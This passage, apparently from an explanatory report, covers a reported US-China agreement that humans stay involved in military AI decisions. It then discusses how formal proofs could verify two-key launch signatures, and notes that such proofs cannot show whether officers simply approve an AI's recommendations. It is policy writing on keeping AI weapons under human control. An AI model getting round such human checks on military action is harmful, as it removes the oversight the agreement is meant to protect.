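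The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish basic safety rules and had discussed superintelligence without defining it, but there is little other evidence of such rules. The next day, Bessent described a narrower result, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

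Engineers could turn part of that commitment into a formal specification. For example, a weapons system might have to reject any launch command not signed with two keys held by officers. A proof could show that the software always checks for both signatures. It couldn't show whether the officers had simply approved whatever an AI system recommended. Each country would also have to let the other confirm that its weapons were running the proven software. Harack and colleagues consider rules for weapons among the hardest to verify.
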